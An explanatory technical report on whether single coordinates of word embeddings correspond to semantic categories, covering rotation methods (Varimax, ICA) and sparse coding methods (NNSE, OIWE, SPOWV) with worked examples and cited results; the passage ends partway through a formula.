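# Sparse and interpretable dimensions in word embeddings, and whether single coordinates match semantic categories

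## What would it mean for one coordinate to stand for a semantic category?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, or list of numbers. A program learns the numbers from which words appear near each other in text, and words with similar meanings end up with similar lists. Each column of the table is a dimension, or coordinate. The best-known embeddings have a few hundred columns, and nobody can say what any one of them represents. If a word's entry in column 117 is 0.42, for example, a reader can't interpret that number on its own.

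Since 2012 researchers have tried to build embeddings in which each column has a meaning, so that a large value marks a word as a vehicle or a disease, for example. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, presented what they believed were the first word vectors that were sparse (mostly zeros), effective in use and easy for people to interpret. Tables of word vectors are now an old technology, but people still make and use them. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained a standard embedding on newer text, partly because the 2014 version had no entry for "covid", and they list interpretability among the reasons to keep using such tables. Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) observe in *LDIR* that the value of each dimension is also hard to trace in current embeddings of whole texts.

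### Counting neighbours

In the 1950s the linguists Joos, Harris and Firth noticed that words which occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the idea with the word "ongchoi". Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic and superb over rice, and who has met spinach and chard in the same company, will guess that it is a leafy green. A program can get to the same place by counting. It goes through a large body of text and records how often each word has each other word nearby, for instance within four words on either side. Here is a corner of such a table, with Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia:

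| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a word's vector. Two words are close when their rows point in nearly the same direction, and the usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

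cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two rows. The bottom divides out the lengths of the rows, because frequent words have long rows and would otherwise look close to everything. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions, though rows of counts never give a cosine below 0. In the three columns *pie*, *data* and *computer*, the cosine is 0.018 for *cherry* and *information* and 0.996 for *digital* and *information*. Vectors can capture a good deal of meaning in this way. Turney and Pantel's survey *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) cites a vector-based system from 2003 that scored 92.5% on multiple-choice synonym questions from an English test, on which the average human score was 64.5%.

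A full-sized count table is very large, and almost all of its entries are zero. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, built one from about 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. It covered 189,533 words and had roughly four columns for each vocabulary word, because they counted a neighbour separately at each of four positions. Half the words had 415 or fewer non-zero entries. Instead of raw counts, they used a score that compares how often a word and a neighbour occur together with how often they would by chance, and they set negative scores to zero.

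Levy and Goldberg call vectors like these "explicit" because every column corresponds to one particular context and so has a name. But a named column does not necessarily stand for a semantic category. The pie column above has large values for the two fruits, but "pie" is only a word that appears near them, and a full column would also have large values for words like "crust" and "bakery". The sugar column matches the fruit category less well, since "information" has a value of 13 there and "strawberry" only 19.

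### Columns without names

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, replaces counting with a guessing task. In its skip-gram version the program starts by giving every word a short vector of random numbers, often 300 of them. (It keeps a second vector for each word in its role as a neighbour.) It then reads through the text. For each real pair of neighbours, such as apricot and jam, it draws a few random words, such as aardvark, to serve as false neighbours. It computes the probability that c is a real neighbour of w as

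P = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w))

and shifts the vectors slightly, so that c · w rises for the real pair and falls for the false ones. After many rounds the guesses themselves are of no further interest, and the vectors are the embedding. GloVe, which Pennington and colleagues published in 2014, reaches a similar kind of table by another route, fitting its vectors to ratios of co-occurrence probabilities across the whole body of text.

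The embeddings in these tables are called dense because nearly every entry is non-zero. Entries can also be negative. Training depends only on dot products, which sum over all the columns, so it doesn't assign a meaning to any single column. Rotating all the axes together would leave every dot product and cosine unchanged. A table can therefore give cherry and strawberry similar vectors without having a column that represents fruit.

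Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, took the word "mathematics", found the GloVe columns where it has its most extreme values, and listed the words with the most extreme values in each of those columns. One list ran "intelligence, government, foreign, security" and another "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses". In a sparse table they made from word2vec vectors, one of the lists for "mathematics" ran "theorem, mathematical, mathematician, equations". They picked only a few words to compare, so the comparison illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

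People accepted columns without names because dense vectors performed better, in every language-processing task according to Jurafsky and Martin. One likely reason is that a count table has separate, unrelated columns for "car" and "automobile", so a word that often occurs near "car" may look unlike a word that often occurs near "automobile". Levy and Goldberg's results suggest that "every task" is a slight overstatement. They tested both kinds of vector on analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?). With an improved scoring formula, the explicit vectors scored 68.2% on one large question set, against 66.7% for word2vec. On a second set, word2vec was ahead, 59.1% to 56.8%. They concluded that the dense table mostly preserves patterns already present in the counts. If so, whatever a dense embedding has learned about fruit and vehicles was already in the text's co-occurrences, and the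 dense embedding lost the columns that a person could read.

### What a column could match

To say that a coordinate stands for a semantic category, we need a list of categories from a source other than the embeddings. Linguists and psychologists have proposed several lists, which differ in ways that matter later in this report.

The most widely used is WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of near-synonyms that express one concept. The relation "is a kind of" links synsets to each other. According to Miller, Beckwith and colleagues in *Introduction to WordNet* (1993), x falls under y if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". A maple is a kind of tree and a tree is a kind of plant, so a maple is a kind of plant, and it inherits the features of everything above it. These links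 form a taxonomy, a hierarchy from which one can choose a category at any level.

WordNet also sorts its synsets much more coarsely, into 45 files with names such as noun.animal and noun.food. Its *lexnames* manual page lists them. Researchers call these broad classes supersenses. There are 26 for nouns, including person, plant, artifact, substance and feeling, and 15 for verbs.

WordNet classifies word senses, whereas a word2vec-style embedding has one row per spelling. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example of "bass", which has eight senses as a noun. The fish people eat belongs to the supersense food and the instrument to artifact. The singer and the instrument share no category in the hierarchy below the very abstract "whole, unit". "Bass" could therefore correctly have large values in both a food column and an artifact column.

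A thesaurus arranged by topic instead groups surgeon, scalpel, nurse and hospital together because they belong to the same scene, though a surgeon is a person and a scalpel is an artifact. Embeddings can lean towards either kind of grouping, depending on the context window, which is the number of words on each side of a word that are used to learn its vector. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment on "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words, its nearest neighbours were other fictional schools, and with a window of five they were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood". So a column whose words don't share a category may still represent a coherent topic.

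A coordinate can also stand for a property. Psychologists have asked people to list what they associate with a thing or to rate it on fixed scales. In 1957 Osgood and colleagues described words by three ratings, for pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control, which form a vector with three named coordinates. Binder and colleagues (2016) used 65 features, chosen on neurobiological grounds, and gave each of 535 words a strength from 0 to 6 on every feature. These coordinates have clear meanings because people assigned them by hand, but that required filling almost 35,000 cells for a very small vocabulary. Embeddings cover far more words, but according to *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026), methods that assign roles to their dimensions still often leave those roles unclear or too coarse.

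### Four claims in one

Saying that a dimension "represents fruit" could mean at least four things, which we can distinguish using a small invented table. A dimension is active for a word when the word's entry in that dimension is not zero.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| plum | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| banana | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| mango | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
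| pie | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| sugar | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The weakest claim is that the dimension is coherent, meaning that its top words (those with the largest values) have something in common that a person can recognise. Researchers usually check this by mixing in a word that doesn't belong and asking people to find it. All three dimensions here would probably pass this test.

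Precision is the share of a dimension's active words that belong to the category. Dimension 1 is active for five words, and three of them (cherry, plum and banana) are fruits, so its precision for fruit is 3/5. Recall is the share of the category's words for which the dimension is active. The table has four fruits, and dimension 1 is active for all of them except mango, so its recall is 3/4.

Precision and recall both depend on the label. If dimension 1 is labeled "sweet things to eat", its precision becomes 5/5 and its recall 5/6, although the table hasn't changed. A poor score may mean that the dimension mixes unrelated words, or only that the list of categories lacks the one it captures.

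Dimension 2 is coherent but fails on recall. Its words are mango and banana, which anyone would label "fruit". Its precision for that label is 2/2, but its recall is only 2/4 because it misses cherry and plum. This kind of failure is easy to overlook in a real embedding, because people normally see only the first few words. Five fruit names at the top of a column don't show whether the next five hundred words are fruits, or how many fruits have a zero in that column. Dimension 2 might deserve the narrower label "tropical fruit", on which its recall would be 2/2. This is one reason why a dimension can match a category more easily in a taxonomy with many levels than in a flat list.

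The last claim, exclusivity, is that no other dimension carries the category. Fruit does not meet it because it is spread over dimensions 1 and 2, with banana on both, so erasing dimension 1 would not remove fruit from the table. Only dimension 3, labeled "vehicle", satisfies all four claims. It is active only for car and truck, and no other dimension is active for them.

Real tables can fail in both of these ways at once. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) plots the vectors of six words from a sparse table with 500 dimensions. The three animal words shared 102 active dimensions, far more than one would expect if a single column stood for "animal", although some of the 102 may also be active for many other words. The three city names mostly used different dimensions, which suggests that any single "city" column would have low recall.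 Six words are a small sample, but they are enough to show that a column with good top words could still fail in either way.

### Why zeros, and why no minus signs

The last three claims are hardly worth testing as they stand in a dense embedding. If every entry is non-zero, every dimension is active for every word. Any dimension in the toy table would then have a recall of 4/4 for fruit and a precision of 4/8, which is just the share of fruits in the vocabulary. One can ignore values below a cut-off, but the scores then depend on the cut-off chosen. The pie column in the Wikipedia counts has the same problem. It is non-zero for all four words, so its precision for fruit is 2/4, and any cut-off between 5 and 60 raises that to 2/2.

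In a sparse embedding, most of the entries for each word are exactly zero. The case for sparsity comes from the way people describe things. Subramanian and colleagues note that when psychologists ask people to list the properties of something, they name a few characteristic ones, and the lists for different words overlap little. In their example, someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but would not list the thousands of things it lacks, such as the Statue of Liberty. A table built on this pattern has only a few non-zero entries for each word.

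The column also has no entries below zero, a property called non-negativity. If negative values are allowed, a reader has to work out what the words with the lowest values have in common, as well as those with the highest. Without negative values, an entry can only record how strongly a word has whatever the column stands for.

The third term, overcomplete, means that the new table has more dimensions than the dense one it came from. If each column holds one category, 300 columns can hold at most 300 categories, and WordNet already had about 70,100 synsets in 1993. Faruqui and colleagues expanded 300-dimensional GloVe vectors to 3,000 dimensions, of which 91% were zero for the average word. The average word therefore still uses about 270 dimensions, nearly as many as before, but different words can now use different columns.

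Count vectors were already long, mostly zero and never negative, but each of their columns stood for a neighbouring word instead of a category. The Pittsburgh argument doesn't lead directly to categories either, because people list properties, and a column for "has large bridges" would include cities, rivers and engineering firms. Sparsity and non-negativity restrict how many nonzero entries a column has and what sign they carry, but not which words get them. One could shuffle the entries of dimension 3 among the eight words so that it was active for plum and truck, and the table would be just as sparse and still non-negative.

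## Why do ordinary embeddings have arbitrary axes, and does rotating them help?

Many different embedding tables fit the same text equally well, and a training run ends at one of them more or less by accident. This is why the columns of a dense embedding are so hard to read. One of the equally good tables may have readable columns, and researchers could switch to it without losing quality. They have searched for such a table with two older statistical methods, factor rotation and independent component analysis.

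### Tables that fit equally well

Put the word vectors in the rows of a matrix W and the neighbour vectors, which GloVe has as well as skip-gram, in the rows of a matrix C. Skip-gram's loss, the number that training tries to make small, depends on the two matrices only through the dot products of their rows, which are the entries of WCᵀ. GloVe's loss adds a constant for each word but otherwise uses the same dot products. Now take any square matrix R that has an inverse, and replace W by WR and C by C(R⁻¹)ᵀ. Then

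(WR)(C(R⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W R R⁻¹ Cᵀ = WCᵀ

This transformation leaves every dot product unchanged, so the loss stays the same. According to *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025), an embedding with K columns has K × K degrees of freedom of this kind, or 90,000 for 300 columns.

An invented example with two columns shows what the freedom does to the words:

| | cherry | strawberry | jam, as a neighbour | cherry · jam | cosine of cherry and strawberry |
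|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.80 |
| Stretched | (4, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (0.5, 2) | 3 | 0.94 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | (0.71, 2.12) | (−0.71, 2.12) | (0, 1.41) | 3 | 0.80 |

The stretched table fits the text as well as the original but puts the two fruits closer together. The turned table keeps both the fit and the cosine because its R is orthogonal, meaning it only turns or reflects the axes. RRᵀ is then the identity, so (WR)(WR)ᵀ = WWᵀ, and all dot products between words stay the same. Unlike the original, the turned table has a column with the same large value for both fruits, but the loss is no lower for it.

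Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) worked this out for word2vec, GloVe and an older method based on count tables in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*. They showed that only orthogonal transformations and a uniform rescaling of the whole table preserve cosines. These account for 44,851 of the 90,000 degrees of freedom in a 300-column embedding. The other 45,149 change the cosines without changing the fit, so one embedding may beat another on a word test partly because of which solution its training happened to reach.

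A convention can easily remove this freedom. Carrington and colleagues require the columns of W to be at right angles to each other and have length 1, and the columns of C to be at right angles too. They then sort them by size and fix their signs, which leaves only one solution. This convention is mathematically convenient, but it gives no reason to expect that any column will represent a category such as fruit.

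### What can favour one set of axes

Training also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the numbers. Plain gradient descent moves straight down the slope. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that rotating its starting point rotates the whole path. Adam, which is widely used for language models, behaves differently because it scales each coordinate separately. If the slope at the first step is (1, 0), Adam takes a step of (s, 0). Rotating that slope by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and Adam then takes a step of (s, s), which is 1.41 times as long.

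*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) analyses losses that depend on two matrices only through their product, as skip-gram's does. Rotating the starting matrices doesn't change the product that gradient descent learns, but it generally changes the one Adam learns, unless the rotation only reorders the columns or flips their signs. Singh also trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but had internal weights rotated relative to each other. With Adam, the two diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the relevant weight products differed by 56%.

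This gives the axes some influence on training, but doesn't guarantee that they acquire meanings. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how much they do in 12 language models. For each of several linguistic features, they found the single coordinate that correlated with it best and checked the correlation on fresh data, then repeated the test after rotating the model's vectors at random. One feature was whether a phrase put a thing in the right category, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems". On this feature, the models' own axes beat random ones by 0.046 on average, and in 10 of the 12 models. The best rotation they could find did far better than the models' own axes in all 12. The advantage of the models' own axes over random ones was close to zero before training and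 grew during it, and de Varda and colleagues name Adam as one possible cause.

They left out the models' embedding tables, so the result is only indirect evidence about word embeddings. GloVe is a rough check, because Pennington and colleagues trained it with AdaGrad, an older optimiser that also scales each coordinate separately. Its columns still match human category lists barely better than random columns do.

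A penalty in the loss fixes the axes much more firmly. The usual sparsity penalty is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For (1, 0) that sum is 1. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which still has length 1 but has an absolute sum of about 1.41. The difference grows with the number of columns. With 300 columns, a vector of length 1 has an absolute sum of 1 if it lies along one axis and about 17.3 if it is spread evenly over all of them. Once training includes this penalty, rotating the table can change the loss, which is lower when the word vectors lie near the axes. Reordering the columns or flipping their signs still leaves the loss unchanged, though a ban on negative entries rules out the flips. Training with such a penalty also changes the vectors themselves, whereas the methods in the rest of this section take a finished embedding and only look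 for better axes.

### Can a rotation make the whole table more interpretable?

Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, proved a result that seems to rule this out. Let every word vector have length 1. Zobnin scores column k by

I(k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)

where the sums run over all pairs of words. A pair adds a lot to the score if both words have large values of the same sign in the column and their whole vectors are also similar. So the score is high when similar words have similar values in that column.

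To get the total for the table, add the scores of all columns. For any pair of words, the products WᵢₖWⱼₖ summed over the columns are just the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ. The total is therefore

Σₖ I(k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

and since it contains nothing but dot products, no rotation can change it. Zobnin reaches the same conclusion with matrices. The column scores are the diagonal entries of (WᵀW)², a rotation Q turns this matrix into Qᵀ(WᵀW)²Q, and the two have the same trace, or diagonal sum.

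A rotation can still move interpretability from some columns to others. On this measure, a single column scores highest when its axis lies along the leading eigenvector of WᵀW, the direction in which the word vectors have the largest sum of squares. Repeating the search at right angles to the axes already found gives the singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis (PCA). (Zobnin writes the score of a direction q as (qᵀWᵀWq)², which is correct only for eigenvectors, but the correct expression has its maximum in the same place.) After this rotation, the leading columns of several Russian embeddings picked out function words, foreign words, surnames, words for kinds of places and fairy-tale characters. Some of the columns match semantic categories, while others reflect the source text, such as a column of words from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

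How much the theorem rules out depends on the measure, which has a serious weakness. In a table where cherry and plum are (1, 0) and car and truck are (0, 1), the first column clearly marks fruits, the second clearly marks vehicles, and each scores 4. Rotating the table by 45 degrees changes the fruits to (0.71, 0.71) and the vehicles to (−0.71, 0.71). Both columns still score 4, even though the second now has the same value for all four words and so can't distinguish fruits from vehicles.

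The total stays constant under rotation because the formula uses a column's values only as products of pairs. It would stay constant even if similarity ratings collected from people replaced Wᵢ · Wⱼ, because the products would still sum to dot products. A measure built on higher powers can change. For example, the sum of the fourth powers of all entries is 4 for the clear table and 2 for the turned one. The proof also doesn't cover measures that start by picking out a column's top words, which include nearly all the tests in practical use. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017), for example, scores a dimension by comparing its top and bottom words with lists of categories. Even Zobnin's plot of interpretability uses only the 50 highest and 50 lowest words of each column. Rotation could raise the total on measures like these, but experiments are needed to find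 out whether it does.

### Rotations from factor analysis

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with factor analysis, which summarises the answers to many survey questions by a few hidden factors. These factors are also fixed only up to a rotation. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, illustrate the standard solution with a survey of engineering students. One question was about defining problems and another about finding engineering interesting. Before rotation, the questions' weights on the two factors were (0.76, −0.39) and (0.63, 0.52), so both had a large weight on the first factor. After rotation, the weights were (0.83, 0.15) and (0.19, 0.79), so the first factor now stands for problem solving and the second for interest.

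Park and colleagues treated words as the questions and columns as the factors. They looked for the rotation that minimises a cost from 1970, the Crawford–Ferguson criterion. With λᵢⱼ for the rotated entry of word i in column j, the cost is

(1 − κ) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₗ≠ⱼ λᵢⱼ² λᵢₗ² + κ Σⱼ Σᵢ Σₗ≠ᵢ λᵢⱼ² λₗⱼ²

The first part is large when a word has large values in several columns. It is 0 for the vector (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.71, 0.71), so it penalizes the 45-degree turn much as the sparsity penalty does. The second part is large when a column has large values for many words. The number κ sets the balance between the two parts. Varimax rotation sets κ to one divided by the number of words, so nearly all the weight goes to the first part. Parsimax gives the second part a little more weight.

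They trained word2vec and GloVe on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 306,491 words and 300 columns, and tested the columns with an automated version of the word intrusion test. For each column, the program took the top five words and added an intruder, a word from the lower half of that column that ranked in the top 10% of some other column. It then divided the average distance from the intruder to the five words by the average distance among the five. A ratio near 1 means the intruder doesn't stand out.

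| | word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Second part of the cost only (κ = 1) | 1.300 | 1.102 |
| Sparse vectors with 3,000 columns (Faruqui and colleagues' method) | 1.089 | 1.050 |

Rotation doesn't change the distances between word vectors, so the rise from 1.258 to 1.596 comes entirely from changes in which words rank highest in each column. The rise also shows that rotation can increase the total of some measures. The comparison with the sparse vectors is much weaker evidence, because the ratio depends on distances between words within each embedding, and those distances differ between the sparse and dense embeddings. A lower ratio for the sparse vectors therefore doesn't show that a person would find their columns harder to read.

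The word lists show a similar improvement. A randomly chosen column of the original word2vec table had the top words "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic". One from the Parsimax version had "pennsylvania, ohio, maryland, philadelphia, illinois", and another had "that, which, when, where, but", which are related by grammar rather than meaning. Scores on word similarity and analogies stayed exactly the same because this rotation left all cosines unchanged. Park and colleagues also tried oblique rotations, which don't keep the axes at right angles and so change the cosines. The oblique version of Varimax improved agreement with human similarity ratings from 0.374 to 0.422 but lowered accuracy on grammatical analogies from 65.2% to 62.4%. Its columns were less coherent than those of the orthogonal version, with a ratio of 1.398.

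Rotated columns still have negative entries, and the two ends of a column can hold unrelated words, so it makes more sense to match a category to one end than to the whole column. One column had "criticizes, excelled, tended" at the top and "october, july, april" at the bottom. In the Parsimax table, the coherence of the two ends had a correlation of −0.73, so a column with one coherent end tended to have a less coherent one opposite. When Park and colleagues chose the end with the larger absolute values in each column, the average ratio rose to 2.442.

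### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) was developed to separate mixed signals, such as a recording of several people talking at once. Applied to an embedding, it models each column as a mixture of hidden sources and estimates those sources.

The program first centres the table by subtracting each column's mean. It then whitens the table by rotating the axes to the principal components, which are uncorrelated, and dividing each component by its standard deviation so that all have variance 1. Whitening changes the cosines because it stretches the table, but it is still one of the transformations that leave the training fit unchanged. The word vectors now have the same variance in every direction, and any further rotation preserves this, so variance can no longer help to choose the axes.

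The last step is to find the rotation that makes the values in each column as far from a Gaussian, or bell curve, as possible. By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so a mixture of sources should look more Gaussian than the sources do. Suppose 1% of all words are fruits and a pure fruit column has one value for them and another for everything else. Its excess kurtosis, which is based on fourth powers and is 0 for a bell curve, is about 95. An equal mixture of two such independent columns has an excess kurtosis of 47.5, and an equal mixture of 300 has about 0.3, which makes it almost indistinguishable from a bell curve. A column that picks out a small group of words therefore stands out sharply. Programs often apply the same idea with a smoother measure than kurtosis.

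Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied this to a 300-column word2vec table. One resulting column had "cars" as its top word and another had "italian", and "ferrari" had large values in both. "Sushi" likewise combined a Japanese column with one for dishes. A distance ratio like the one in Park and colleagues' experiment was 1.04 for whitened vectors on roughly their original axes, 1.13 for PCA, 1.26 for Varimax and 1.57 for ICA. The PCA and ICA tables are rotations of each other, so the difference between their ratios comes only from the choice of axes. ICA also did best on analogies and word similarity when they kept only the few largest entries of each word and set the rest to zero.

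They also ran ICA separately on embeddings of English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, and used translation pairs only afterwards to match up the columns. More surprisingly, columns for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals appeared in all seven languages. Many columns also matched ones from BERT, an early transformer language model, and from models trained on images. This agreement is hard to explain if the axes are accidents of one training run.

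"Universal" is still too strong a word. The best-known plots show only the 100 best-matched columns out of 300. When Yamagiwa and colleagues used the matched columns to translate English words into five other languages, the first answer was right 19.5% of the time, compared with about 85% for a mapping learned from translation pairs and 0.9% for PCA. But when they scrambled each table with a random rotation and rescaling, ICA's accuracy hardly changed, at 18.6%. ICA thus recovers much the same axes from any of the equally fitting tables, which a remedy for arbitrary axes has to do.

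In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) also tested interpretability with human annotators. They trained 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings on news text and tested both ends of every dimension, 1,024 ends in all. Each question showed four of the most extreme words at one end and one intruder, so a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Three annotators found the intruder at an average of 317 ends for the original dimensions and 426 for the ICA components. If they recognised some ends and guessed at the rest, they recognised about 141 ends for word2vec and about 276 for ICA. Most components separate a small group of words at one end only, so the ICA figure corresponds to slightly more than half of the 512 components.

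Musil and Mareček then gave the test to language models. GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions, so they asked each question five times, rotating the order of the words, and required three correct answers. GPT-3.5 found the intruder at 292 ends for word2vec, 274 for PCA and 467 for ICA. This ranking matches the human results where both exist. GPT-4 found the intruder at 524 ends for ICA and 273 for word2vec. The low PCA score is loosely consistent with Zobnin's theorem, since PCA concentrates structure in its first columns and leaves little in the rest.

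Many of the components were narrower or odder than a textbook category. Years, percentages and basketball scores each had their own component, as did the surnames of famous people called David. In embeddings trained on fiction, multiplying each word's values on a sound component and an animal component gave the highest scores to "growl", "barking" and "purr". A word's category may therefore lie in a combination of components, even when each component is easy to interpret.

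More recent papers apply these methods to other embeddings. *SCDTour* (2025) sorts and merges ICA columns to explain how word meanings changed over time. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) tests whether the vectors of a model that embeds images and captions together contain any structure that a rotation could expose, then applies Varimax to them. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) interprets ICA columns of current text-embedding models by their top words and describes the match as "not perfect".

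The largest recent check is *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), which ran ICA on three language models. It included each model's input table, which is a word embedding in the sense used here because it has one fixed vector per token (a word or piece of a word). In the table of Qwen 3.5 2B, "king" and "queen" both had large values on a component labelled "Royal". "Queen" also had large values on "Woman, Female" and on "Letter Q", so some components reflect spelling and others meaning. Across all layers of the three models, experts gave high-confidence labels to 127 of 150 randomly sampled components, and a second expert supported 121 of the 127 after testing them on new prompts. Only 54 of the 150 were mainly about particular words. Many of the others tracked phrases, sentence structure or the type of document.

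### How far a rotation can go

An orthogonal rotation neither adds nor removes information. If a column for dishes appears after rotation, that direction was already in the dense table but was not aligned with any one of the original axes. The intruder results suggest that this is true of a good share of the columns in an ordinary embedding.

Almost all of this evidence is about top words, though, and the claim about top words is the weakest of the four in the fruit example. A rotation doesn't produce zeros, so precision and recall still depend on a cut-off, as they do on the original axes.

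The number of columns is a harder limit, and Yamagiwa and colleagues list it among the limitations of ICA. One rotation can align many features with axes if the features are few compared with the columns. de Varda and colleagues, who knew in advance which features they wanted, fitted one rotation to 16 sets of features together and did as well as with a separate rotation for each set. But a rotation doesn't add columns, so it can't give each category its own when there are more categories than columns. For example, with two columns, three groups of words, say fruits, vehicles and animals, might point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. If the first axis runs along the fruits, the vehicles have 0.5 on it and the animals −0.5. No two groups are at right angles, so no rotation can put more than one of them on an axis.

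## How does sparse coding make dimensions that few words share?

Sparse coding writes each word vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called atoms, chosen from a list called a dictionary. The weights form the word's new vector, its code, and each atom corresponds to one column of the new table. There can be more atoms than original columns, and they don't have to be at right angles. Sparse coding can therefore give fruits, vehicles and animals an axis each even when the groups point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a two-column table, which a rotation can't do.

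Suppose the dictionary has three atoms of length 1, one along each group. A vehicle word of length 1 can then have the code (0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1), because the fruit atom and the animal atom add up to the vehicle atom. The entries of (0, 1, 0) sum to 1 and those of (1, 0, 1) sum to 2, so a penalty on the sum favours the first code, which has only one active column. We placed these atoms by hand, but a program has to find the atoms and the codes together, without labels for which words are vehicles.

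### Non-Negative Sparse Embedding

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell did this for words in 2012 with a method they called Non-Negative Sparse Embedding (NNSE). Its input is a matrix X built from co-occurrence counts, with one row for each word. The program looks for a matrix of codes A, with one row per word and 1,000 columns, and a dictionary D, with one row per atom, that make

Σᵢ ( |Xᵢ − AᵢD|² + λ Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ| )

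as small as possible. AᵢD is the weighted sum of atoms for word i, so the first term measures how badly the code rebuilds the original row. The second term is the penalty, and λ sets its weight. No entry of A may be negative, and no atom may be longer than 1. Without the limit on length, the program could double every atom and halve every code. That would leave the reconstruction unchanged and halve the penalty without producing a single zero.

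The absolute-value penalty makes entries exactly zero. For a single atom of length 1, let p be the component of a word's vector along it. The word's entry a minimises (p − a)² + λa, so it equals p − λ/2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.2, a word with p = 0.8 gets an entry of 0.7, and a word with p = 0.05 gets exactly 0. A penalty on a² would give p/(1 + λ) instead, so the word with p = 0.05 would keep an entry of about 0.04, and thousands of other weakly related words would also keep small entries. With many atoms, p is the component of what the other atoms leave unexplained, and the cut-off works the same way.

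### Learning from running text

NNSE has to hold the whole matrix in memory. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings*, avoided this with OIWE, a version of skip-gram that reads the text as a stream. It is skip-gram with one added rule, which turns any entry that would become negative into a zero:

new entry = max(0, old entry + γ × gradient)

Here the gradient is the direction that improves the program's guesses about neighbours, and γ is the step size.

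OIWE has no dictionary and no sparsity penalty, but the rule still pushes unrelated words into different columns. In skip-gram's formula, a dot product of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half that two words are neighbours. If no entry is negative, neither number can go any lower. The best the program can do for a pair of false neighbours is therefore to bring the dot product to exactly 0, which requires the two words to have no active column in common. (OIWE uses one table for both roles, so this applies directly to the word vectors.)

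Setting many entries to zero in one step can distort a word's vector, so Luo and colleagues added a check on how many positive entries a step would push below zero. If the step would do this in at least 5 of the 300 columns (1/60), the program multiplies the step size by 0.6 and tries again, down to a fixed minimum. On 203 word pairs that people had rated for similarity, this version scored 71.7, compared with 63.7 for simple clipping and 67.4 for ordinary skip-gram trained on the same text. On MEN, a set of 3,000 pairs, simple clipping scored 57.6, the checked version 56.7, and skip-gram 52.6. Human judges found the columns of the checked version much easier to read.

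The results depended more on the number of columns than skip-gram's did. Some scores fell quickly when the number changed from 300 to 200 or 400, but the MEN score rose to 68.7 with 400. In *Sparse Word Embeddings Using ℓ1 Regularized Online Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016) instead added a sparsity penalty to word2vec's training, using the version that predicts a word from its neighbours.

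### Recoding a finished embedding

Faruqui and colleagues wanted a method that would work on any dense embedding, however someone had made it. Their Sparse Overcomplete Word Vectors (often shortened to SPOWV) take a finished table as input. If xᵢ is the dense vector of word i and aᵢ its code, both now written as columns, the program minimises

Σᵢ ( |xᵢ − Daᵢ|² + λ Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ| ) + τ|D|²

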